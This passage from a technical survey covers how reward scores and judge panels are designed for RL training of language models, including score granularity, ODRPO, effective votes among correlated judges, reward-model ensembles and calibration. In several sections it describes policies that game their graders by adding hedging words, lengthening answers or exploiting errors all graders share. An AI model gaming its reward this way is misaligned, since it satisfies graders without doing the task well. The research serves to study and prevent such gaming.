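specificity = ε(2 − ε)

The tolerance with the best average is 2/3 of a level, which gives 0.78 for discriminative ability and 0.89 for specificity. If the scale has only two levels, a cut-off halfway between them gives 1 for both. This perfect result depends on errors never exceeding half a level and on the developer knowing where the levels lie. Real graders offer neither guarantee, so the method has to estimate which scores belong together:

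1. Score each response four times using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units each time. The spread of the scores gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty, σ.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores lie within a chosen distance, Δ, of each other.
3. Merge responses into clusters, as long as this probability exceeds a threshold, p*, for every pair in a cluster.
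4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank as the reward.

If two scores differ by d and their uncertainties are σ₁ and σ₂, the probability in the second step is

P = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. Suppose two responses each have an uncertainty of 3. If their scores are 4 points apart, P is 0.92 and they can share a cluster, but if they are 8 points apart, P is 0.68 and they stay separate. Ranks don't preserve the size of the gaps, so a response that is far better than the others may rank only one place above them.

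They tried the method on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which prompts can have several equally good answers:

| Reward model | Specificity, before → after merging | Discriminative ability, before → after | Benchmark's own score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
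| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Merging improved the average of the two new measures for every model but lowered the benchmark's own score, sometimes by a lot. The benchmark gives most weight to whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a model fails a prompt if even one cluster contains both kinds. Averaging the four dropout scores without merging did not raise specificity for any model.

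A more direct test is to train policies on both raw and merged scores. Viswanathan and colleagues did this in a controlled experiment, using reward models they built to mostly prefer responses that followed the instructions, but also to slightly prefer hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When hedging accounted for 20% of the training preferences, policies trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedges. Policies trained on merged scores hedged less and kept most of their ability to follow instructions.

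Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, using three seeds for each setting. Across three tests of maths and instruction following, merged scores gave better results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and roughly level results in the other 14. In some of those 14, a failed run widened the standard deviation, which made a difference harder to establish. With merged Skywork V2 scores, for example, one policy answered the worked examples in its MATH prompts instead of the question. Raw scores sometimes caused the same failure. The method slowed training by about 15%, and the developer has to choose Δ and p* for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues chose theirs using only 13 handwritten prompts.

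Finer scores helped in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the original rewards tied for about a third of pairs, while coarser scores helped in the study by Viswanathan and colleagues, where the original scores never tied. Both results would make sense if the best step size is close to the smallest difference the grader can detect reliably. Nobody has shown this directly. Doing so would require training with the same grader at several step sizes.

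### Finer scores from the same judge

A judge that prints a whole number discards information the model has already computed. Before printing a score, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) averages all the scores, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. At a temperature of zero, it prints 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

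The weighted score contains no noise from the random choice of a number. It also reduces the dependence on wording that Feng and colleagues found at temperature zero. If rewording the instructions shifts a judge's preference for a response from 60% to 40%, the weighted verdict moves from 0.6 to 0.4 instead of reversing completely. If the judge writes its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so some call noise remains.

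*TrustJudge* asks the judge for a score on a finer scale, for example out of 100 instead of 5, and converts the weighted average back to the original range. The probabilities of the valid scores must add up to 1, which a developer can ensure by dividing each by their sum. (The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential function to the probabilities first. Taken literally, this would give a judge's only plausible score a weight of less than 3% on a 100-point scale and pull every result toward the middle.)

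With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the full *TrustJudge* method reduced the share of response pairs for which separate scores contradicted a direct comparison from 23.3% to 14.9%. This result is about evaluation and doesn't show whether weighted scores train better policies. Weighted scores are nearly continuous, so standard-deviation normalisation can enlarge tiny differences between them. *TrustJudge* includes an optional tolerance that treats close scores as ties, and a small positive value worked best in its tests. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

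A developer without that access can average repeated pass-or-fail verdicts, which contain more information than one might think. Suppose a judge passes a response when its impression, true quality plus call noise, exceeds the pass mark. The chance of a pass is then

P(pass) = Φ((quality − pass mark) / noise standard deviation)

A response exactly at the pass mark passes 50% of the time, one that is one noise standard deviation above it passes 84% of the time, and one that is two above it passes 98% of the time. The average of many verdicts therefore shows how good the response is. A noiseless judge would pass both responses above the mark every time, so repeating the judgment would not separate them.

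This works only near the pass mark, because responses three and four standard deviations above it both pass more than 99.8% of the time. The noise must also affect the judge's assessment before the judge compares it with the pass mark. If the noise instead only flips finished verdicts at random, all correct responses have the same chance of passing, so averaging recovers only whether a response was correct.

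Even with one verdict per response, a judge of the first kind gives slightly better responses a slightly higher average reward. The policy can learn from this difference over many updates, although each verdict is a very noisy measure of quality.

### Adding noise to the reward

Engineers use the same principle when they add noise to a sound or an image before rounding it, a technique called dithering. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, borrow the name for a method that adds noise after grading:

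reward used in training = observed reward + random noise

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It is independent of the response, so it adds no information about differences in quality that the grader missed.

Reported accuracy was nevertheless higher with the noise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 52.6% on MATH with the noise and 48.0% without it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 90.8% with the noise and 89.1% without it. Wei and colleagues report that 1,000 steps of training with noise gave better results than 9,000 steps of ordinary GRPO. Noise about a fifth as large had little effect, and noise ten times as large lowered performance. They give no error margins for these accuracies.

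Wei and colleagues argue that discrete rewards alternate between giving no signal and causing sudden large updates, and that the noise smooths this out and encourages exploration. But when every response in a group gets the same score, standard-deviation normalisation enlarges the noise to the size of an ordinary reward difference. If all eight responses are correct, the one with the highest noise gets an advantage of about +1.6 on average, and training makes about half of the correct responses less likely. These effects cancel out over many updates. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, but only for the plain expected reward, without normalisation within groups.

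The method raised GSM8K accuracy from 86.1% to 87.7% with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so enlarged noise is also not the whole explanation. When Wei and colleagues added the noise to a reward model's continuous scores, it made no noticeable difference. A developer whose judge already has call noise therefore has little reason to add more.

### Splitting a scale into thresholds

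ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues proposed after auditing their noisy judge, keeps the fine scale but changes how the algorithm computes advantages. It turns a score from 1 to 10 into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the score at least 1, at least 2, and so on. For each threshold k, let r be 1 if the response reaches it and 0 if not, let μ be the share of the group that reaches it, and let σ be the standard deviation of those zeros and ones. The response's advantage is a weighted sum over the thresholds:

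advantage = Σ w × (r − μ)/σ

Thresholds that all or none of the responses reach contribute nothing. The weights, w, favour thresholds that about half the group reaches. In the version called Gini weighting,

w = √k × (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ))

A second version, Gini-median, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median score. After summing over the thresholds, Patel and colleagues normalise the advantages over the whole batch.

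The aim is to stop one bad grade from distorting the rest of the group. Suppose four responses deserve a 6 and four deserve a 7, but call noise turns one of the 7s into a 1. The table shows the resulting advantages, rescaled within the group so that the methods are comparable:

| Method | Responses graded 7 | Responses graded 6 | Response misgraded as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with correct grades | +1.00 | −1.00 | (graded 7: +1.00) |
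| GRPO | +0.67 | +0.13 | −2.56 |
| ODRPO without weights | +0.59 | +0.21 | −2.60 |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | +0.84 | −0.02 | −2.43 |
| ODRPO, Gini-median weights | +0.99 | −0.19 | −2.22 |

In this example, every method still penalizes the misgraded response. Only the weighted versions preserve more of the difference between the 6s and the 7s than GRPO does, and splitting the scale without weights preserves slightly less. The misgraded response misses five thresholds that all the others reach, and at each one it is penalized as the only failure.

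Normalising over the batch also limits the harm from using a fine scale. Without weights, the scores in a group with one 8 and seven 7s differ at only one threshold, so the 8 gets a total advantage of 2.65. The scores in a group with one 10 and seven 1s differ at nine thresholds, so the 10 gets nine times as much. Standard GRPO would give both the 8 and the 10 an advantage of 2.65.

Patel and colleagues trained two models on general user requests and tested them on factual accuracy, conversation and instruction following. They compared ODRPO with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The figures are averages over the three tests:

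| Model and base method | Base method alone | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 46.9% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 44.5% | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2% | 44.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 43.8% | 44.8% | 45.2% |

ODRPO scored 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in every row, with no measurable increase in training time. The results have no error margins, and gains this small could partly reflect the random seed. Some individual scores fell, such as instruction following for Qwen2.5-7B with MaxRL, which dropped from 66.1% to about 64.5%.

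Patel and colleagues also graded each response up to 32 times and used the most common grade as the reward. Ordinary MaxRL's highest win rate on the conversation test was 54.6%, with 16 grades per response, while ODRPO with Gini-median weights reached 57.2% with one. If that result holds up in other runs, changing the advantage formula would take much less compute than collecting more grades.

They also give a theoretical reason to split the scale. They show that when rewards have more than two levels, the average GRPO update does not correspond to climbing any single fixed objective. With thresholds one point apart, ODRPO without weights does have one:

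objective = average over prompts of (2/π) × Σ arcsin(√P)

Here P is the probability that a response reaches a given threshold, and the sum runs over all thresholds above the lowest. A fixed objective makes the method's long-run behaviour easier to analyse but does not make the judge's scores more accurate.

### Choosing a scale from the audit

The choice of scale should start with the true reward, which is the standard the designer wants to apply. If that standard has only two values, such as whether a final answer is correct, a pass-or-fail reward is enough, and partial credit would reward wrong answers. The steps below are for tasks in which quality varies by degree.

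1. **Set the step from the call noise.** Rounding scores to steps of size h adds an error with a variance of about h²/12. A step equal to the standard deviation of the call noise therefore adds only 8% to the noise variance, a step twice that size adds 33%, and one three times that size adds 75%. A step of one to two standard deviations is a sensible range. For the judge in the worked example, with noise of 1 point and a quality spread of 2, this means five to ten levels. Reliability would fall from 0.80 to about 0.79 with one-point steps and 0.75 with two-point steps. A 100-point scale could recover only that small loss.

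2. **Check the step against trusted scores.** Call noise gives no guidance for a reward model that repeats its scores exactly, and it underestimates the error of any judge with persistent errors. The developer can take pairs of responses to the same prompt, sort them by the gap between their scores, and see how often the grader and the trusted grader prefer the same response. If they agree 75% of the time only when the gap exceeds 3 points, smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. (The 75% is a convention, and a stricter developer could choose 90%.) If this gap is larger than the step from the call noise, it is the safer choice.

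3. **Decide what to do with small gaps.** If the algorithm only subtracts the mean or divides by a shared standard deviation, small gaps produce small advantages, and the developer can leave them in. If it divides by each group's own standard deviation, merging close scores is worth testing. Rounding to a fixed grid is not enough, because noise still pushes some scores across the boundaries. Even with a step of two noise standard deviations, eight equally good responses would all receive the same score less than 5% of the time.

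4. **Compare the candidate scales on the same responses.** A judge may behave differently when asked for a number instead of a verdict, so the developer should have it grade the audit responses in each format. The format whose scores correlate best with the trusted scores within prompts is the best starting point. The tie rate can explain a poor result, but a low tie rate is no recommendation in itself, since a grader that gave every response a random number would have a tie rate of zero.

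5. **Repeat the comparison as the policy improves.** Once most responses reach a fixed pass mark, uniform groups become common, and the developer needs a higher pass mark or more levels near the top of the scale.

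## Averaging several grades

A different scale changes how a grader expresses its judgment but doesn't make the judgment less noisy. To reduce the noise, a developer can combine several grades for each response. Repeating one grader averages out its call noise but not its persistent errors. A panel of different graders can also dilute a persistent error that only one member makes. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same data from different random starts dilutes errors that arise by chance in training, but not those that come from the data.

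### How much an average removes

Suppose k grades of a response each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two grades have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k grades then has

error variance = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), four grades cut the variance to a quarter. If the errors are identical (ρ = 1), extra grades achieve nothing. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent grades that would do equally well, or the number of effective votes:

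effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand grades are worth less than two independent ones.

Late in training, the worked example has a quality spread of 0.5 and an error variance of 1, so a single grade has a reliability of 0.2. The table shows what more grades do:

| Grades per response | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if half the error variance is shared |
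|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Averaging four independent grades reduces the share of responses that training pushes the wrong way from 35% to 25%. If the grades have half their error variance in common, the share falls only to 32%.

When all the grades come from one grader, they share its persistent error. Averaging reduces the noise that varies between calls but not this error, and standard-deviation normalisation then scales up what remains. If half the error variance is persistent, the persistent error supplies 40% of the squared advantages with one grade and 57% with four. If the policy can exploit this error, repeated grading gives it a steadier signal to follow.

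### Repeating one grader

Grading each response several times may help only a little. Patel and colleagues tested up to 32 grades per response. With ordinary MaxRL, going from one grade to 16 raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, which could be luck, and 32 grades did slightly worse than 16. Repeated grading looked more useful with ODRPO's Gini-median weights, where going from one grade to 32 raised the win rate by 2.6 points, to 59.8%.

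Patel and colleagues used the most common grade, which loses part of the benefit of collecting several grades. If five calls return 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the most common grade is 6 and the mean is 7.2. The mean works well when noise scatters the grades around one value. If a judge's grades split evenly between 2 and 10, the mean is 6, which no call returned, and the rubric probably needs rewriting.

Averaging only helps if repeated calls to the judge can return different grades, so the developer has to turn off the cache and keep some randomness in the judge. Wording the instructions differently for each call also averages out errors that depend on the wording. Every response in the group should be graded with the same set of wordings, so that any leniency caused by one wording cancels when the group's mean is subtracted.

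### Panels share their mistakes

A panel of different judges would be much more useful than repeated calls to one judge if the judges made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

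The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. The total was 2.4 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and 2.0 on a test in which judges picked the better of two responses. At a correlation of 0.39, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. The first five judges already provided 2.0, and using only the best judge from each developer reduced the total to 1.9.

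Majority voting reached 72.0% accuracy on the first dataset. Kohli calculates that it would have reached about 94% if judges with the same error rates had erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8% on that dataset and beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three tests. However, a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy calculated for independent errors.

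Some of the shared errors may be on items where the human majority is debatable. This can't explain all of them, because the panel had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Newer and more accurate judges seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, and each model picked the better response in 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so averaging all three reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges would. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This also weakens the case for using agreement among several strong models as a trusted label.

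The errors of ten small open judges (five models, each with two styles of instructions) had a lower correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The correlation between the errors of frontier and small judges was only 0.07, so adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. More effective votes did not always make the majority more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

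An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the labels on pairs where position-biased judges had favoured the response labelled worse. At a reversal rate of 20%, the apparent number of effective votes calculated from correlations among the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority vote had become less reliable.

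These correlations describe judges' errors across different questions. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an error that every judge makes equally on all eight responses cancels. The correlation that affects training could therefore be lower than the published ones, or higher if judges share a bias toward particular features of a response, such as length.

### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

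The effective-vote formula applies to the mean. Two other rules put more weight on the lowest grades or on disagreement:

minimum = lowest of the k grades

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of the k grades

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement costs. The rules can reverse the order of two responses. Here λ is 0.5:

| | Grades | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
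| Response B | 10, 9, 5 | 8.0 | 5 | 5.7 |

The variance of B's grades is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.67. The penalised mean ranks A above B whenever λ is above 0.21, so the ranking depends on a value the developer has to choose. Doubling the scale doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must change with the scale.

Whether B should lose depends on why the third grader gave it a 5. Suppose B contains a stock phrase that lowers its true quality by half a point but earns three undeserved points from one of the three graders. The mean rises by 3/3 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so training rewards the phrase. The minimum falls by half a point, as long as one of the other graders gives the lowest score. If all three graders overrate the phrase, neither the mean nor the minimum helps. The penalised mean doesn't help either, because the graders agree.

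If the 5 is only call noise, taking the minimum gives a good response too low a score. In the late example, with four grades and independent, bell-shaped errors, the mean has a reliability of 0.50, the penalised mean 0.42 and the minimum 0.34. The minimum is less reliable than the mean because it keeps only the grade with the most negative error, and the penalised mean is less reliable because the variance of four grades is itself a noisy estimate.

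Taking the minimum of several pass-or-fail grades means requiring a unanimous pass. Suppose three graders each pass 10% of wrong responses and reject 20% of correct ones, independently. Requiring a unanimous pass cuts false positives to 0.1% but raises false negatives to 49%, so J falls from 0.70 to 0.51. A majority vote gives 2.8% false positives, 10.4% false negatives and a J of 0.87. The majority vote is better against random errors, but unanimity is worth the extra false negatives when the main danger is a wrong response that fools only some of the graders.

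The minimum can also depend almost entirely on one consistently harsh judge. If a judge scores everything two points lower than the others, its grade is nearly always the lowest. Subtracting each judge's average over the group from its grades before taking the minimum prevents this.

### Early experiments with reward models

Research on these rules began with reward models and overoptimisation, in which the observed reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for true reward. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train five much smaller reward models (44 million parameters in the main experiment), which differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

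The first test used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules improved the final true reward over the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation, while selecting by the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

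The results were weaker when Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with Proximal Policy Optimization. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that large noticeably lowered the final true reward.

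*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the models differed in their pretraining seed than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but both still allowed reward hacking because some errors appeared in every member.

Running several reward models takes a lot of memory, so later work tried to reduce it. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three separate output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Over three training seeds, the policy did about as well as with three full reward models, again using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to save memory, such as averaging the parameters of several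 reward models into one. It also reports that an ensemble of small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better in one comparison than an ensemble of output layers. In both kinds of ensemble, the members share most of their network, so by the reasoning in *Helping or Herding?* they should also share more errors than separate reward models do.

### Panels of judges inside training

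Most methods of combining grades from language-model judges have been tried only on fixed sets of responses. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of such methods in reinforcement learning. They cite a method that models the judges' shared biases. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody had trained a policy on its output.

An exception is *Judging the Judges* (2026), in which Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and scientific questions and changed only the judges. They then tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.257, and policies trained with one of five single judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339.

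| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Mean of the two | 0.307 |
| Mean of the two, dropping strong disagreements | 0.347 |

A plain mean of two judges was therefore worse than the better judge alone. Liu and colleagues dropped the ratings when they differed by more than 30% of the scale, which affected about 5% of responses. They replaced each such response's reward with the mean of the rest of its group, which gives it an advantage of zero. With this rule and weights based on each judge's confidence, they reached 0.364 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

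These results are promising but fragile. GPT-4o-mini was on the best panel and also graded the HealthBench test. The researchers tried several disagreement thresholds and reported the best one. The HealthBench intervals come from resampling, and a four-point gain from dropping 5% of responses is large enough to warrant more training seeds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they used five seeds, and the best panel scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference of less than one question on the 99-question test half.

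Dropping disagreements also can't remove a bias that both judges share. Liu and colleagues reported answer lengths for four single judges, and with each one the trained policy's answers were about two to three times as long as the untrained model's. A panel of such judges would still reward length. When Liu and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and added a penalty for long answers, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, though this test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which put long ones at a disadvantage. Correcting a known shared bias directly may be cheaper than adding judges in the hope that one of them lacks it.

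### Deciding whether more grades are worth their cost

The developer can have every candidate grader score the responses from the audit. For responses that also have a trusted score, the developer can compute each grader's error within the prompt, as in the audit. The correlations between these errors then give the number of effective votes for the comparisons that GRPO makes. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

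Errors in the trusted scores become part of every grader's measured error, which makes the graders look more alike than they are. The effect can be small. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The responses that every grader misjudged in the same direction are still worth reading, because no rule for combining the grades can correct those errors.

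The developer should measure the correlation between the graders' errors on the policy's own outputs, and measure it again during the run. A policy that learns to satisfy a whole panel will tend to move toward responses that all the graders overrate, so errors that were nearly independent at the start may become correlated.

The same money could instead buy one call to a better grader. In the late example, suppose a stronger judge costs as much as four calls to the current one. Its error must have a standard deviation below 0.5 to beat the average of four independent grades. If half the current grader's error variance is shared between calls, a standard deviation below 0.79 is enough. Kohli's results suggest that a strong single judge will often beat a panel at the same price. Repeated calls are more competitive when an audit finds a lot of call noise and little persistent error.

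The same money could also pay for more responses. With mean-centred advantages, the noise in the gradient is roughly proportional to

(quality variance + call variance / m) / K

for K responses with m grades each. In the late example, eight responses with four grades each give (0.25 + 0.25)/8 = 0.063, while 32 responses with one grade each give 1.25/32 = 0.039. Both plans use 32 grades, and the second is better because it also samples more of what the policy can do. However, it needs 24 more responses, which cost money to generate and train on. Minimising the noise for a fixed total budget gives

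best m ≈ (call noise standard deviation / quality standard deviation) × √(cost of a response / cost of a grade)

Early in training, the ratio of call noise to quality is 0.5, so one grade per response is enough unless a response costs far more than a grade. Late in training, the ratio is 2. Two grades are then best if a response and a grade cost the same, four if a response costs four times as much as a grade, and one if a grade costs four times as much as a response. Persistent errors are grouped with quality in this formula because more calls don't reduce them, so they lower the best number of grades.

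These calculations assume that lower noise leads to a better policy, which only training can confirm. A fair test trains policies with each option on the same total budget, including the extra grades, and compares them over several seeds.

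## Graders that report their own uncertainty

Averaging gives every response the same number of grades, including those whose first score was right. If a grader reported how uncertain it was about each score, the training algorithm could treat uncertain scores differently. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is higher when the grader is wrong.

### What each kind of estimate can detect

| Estimate | How to obtain it | Errors it can reveal |
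|---|---|---|
| Spread between calls | Grade the same response several times, perhaps with reworded instructions | Call noise, plus dependence on wording if the wording varies |
| Output probability | Read the probability the judge gives each possible verdict | Close decisions at the moment of the verdict |
| Disagreement between models | Grade the response with several graders | Errors that only some of the graders make |
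| Probe | Train a small model to predict, from the numbers inside the judge's network (its activations), whether the verdict is right | Errors that resemble labelled ones, even if they repeat on every call |
| Distance from training data | Compare the network's internal summary of the response with those from the reward model's training | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of response |
| Conformal weight | Compare one of the estimates above with the errors on a labelled calibration set | Whatever the underlying estimate reveals |

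None of these methods can detect a mistake that the grader makes with full confidence, and exploitable errors are often of this kind. Suppose a judge has learned a false medical claim. It passes every response that contains the claim, with a stated probability of 0.99, and its activations look the same as they do for a true claim. Other judges may have learned the same false claim. If labelled examples showed that a fifth of the judge's 0.99 verdicts were wrong, the developer could lower all of those probabilities to 0.80, but this would not separate the wrong verdicts from the right ones.

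A linear probe can estimate a judge's accuracy better than the judge's stated confidence does. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such probes on the activations at the last token of a judge's output. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and questions that have correct answers, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.025 for the probe, 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence and 0.208 for the agreement among ten samples. However, the probe had been trained on thousands of labelled verdicts from the same dataset. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark it had not seen, the probe's gap was 0.067, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence, because its confidence was too low for verdicts that were mostly right. All these results are on fixed data.

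### Testing the estimate

Suppose a judge states the probability that each of 1,000 responses is correct, and a trusted grader then marks them all:

| Stated probability | Responses | Correct responses | Actual share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A judge is calibrated if the two shares match in every row. This one is overconfident when it leans toward a pass. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of responses, and comes to 0.12 here. (Real judges state many different probabilities, so the developer first sorts them into bins, usually ten.)

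A useless estimate can pass this test. About 47.5% of the responses are correct, so a judge that stated 0.475 every time would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score exposes it:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The judge in the table scores 0.178, and the constant judge scores 0.249. Replacing each stated probability with the actual share in its row would lower the first judge's score to 0.160. The remaining 0.160 comes from the judge's inability to distinguish some correct responses from wrong ones, which recalibration can't fix.

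The developer should test ranking separately, by measuring the chance that a random correct response gets a higher stated probability than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. That chance is 0.83 here, compared with 0.5 for guessing. As with reliability, the developer should compute it within prompts.

To be useful for deciding which grades to distrust, a judge's reported uncertainty should be higher for its errors than for its correct grades. If the judge passes every response with a stated probability above 0.5, it makes 235 errors, and 125 of them are among the 300 responses with stated probabilities of 0.30 or 0.70. Regrading those 300 perfectly would remove 53% of the errors, compared with 30% for a random 300. The other 110 errors have stated probabilities of 0.05 or 0.95, so regrading only the uncertain responses would miss them.

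A grader that reports a score and a standard deviation needs a slightly different check. If its errors are normally distributed, the trusted score should fall within one stated standard deviation of the grader's score about 68% of the time.

An uncertainty estimate that passes a check before training can fail later, because the policy's responses change. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, saved responses every ten steps of a training run and compared the observed reward with the reward from a larger model, which stood in for true reward. On a summarisation task, an estimate based on distance from the training data rose steadily as the two rewards diverged, but disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not.

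Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured their judge's calibration on all 25,600 responses that a policy produced during training. The calibration error was 0.074 when the policy trained on a broad set of maths problems and 0.11 when it trained on a set that the untrained policy mostly failed. On the second set, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

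A change in the policy's success rate alone can cause such a shift. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge on answers of which 36% were correct. If answers scored 0.8 there were correct 80% of the time, the judge's evidence raised the odds of correctness from 0.36/0.64 to 0.8/0.2 = 4, a factor of 7.1. When only 17% of answers are correct, the same evidence gives odds of 7.1 × 0.17/0.83 = 1.46, or a probability of 0.59.

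The developer should therefore repeat all these tests on responses from later checkpoints, with fresh trusted labels. A hundred labels are enough to detect a large shift in calibration, since the standard error of the average accuracy is at most five percentage points. They may also be enough to correct the shift. Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced the calibration error on programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090 by refitting on 100 labels.

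### Using a calibrated probability as the reward

A judge that is 70% sure can give a reward of 0.7 instead of a pass. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in four steps:

1. Ask the judge whether the final answer is correct, and read the probability it gives to "correct".
2. Ask again with the two options in reverse order, and average the two probabilities. This removes a preference for whichever option comes first.
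3. Correct the average, p, with a formula fitted to labelled answers.
4. Use the result as the reward, and subtract the group's mean.

The formula in the third step is called Platt scaling:

corrected odds = e^b × (p / (1 − p))^a

Fitting it to 1,024 labelled maths answers gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. These values lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.85 and one of 0.5 to 0.36.

The fourth step leaves out standard-deviation normalisation, which would make a gap between scores of 0.48 and 0.52 count as much as a gap between a certain fail and a certain pass, and so discard the judge's uncertainty.

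On a fixed set of answers from other models, the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. A general-purpose model of the same size managed 71%. Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 maths problems for 100 steps and changed only the reward:

| Reward | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| General-purpose model's calibrated probability | 75.5% |
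| Specialised judge's calibrated probability | 76.8% |
| Answer checker with the reference answers | 76.9% |

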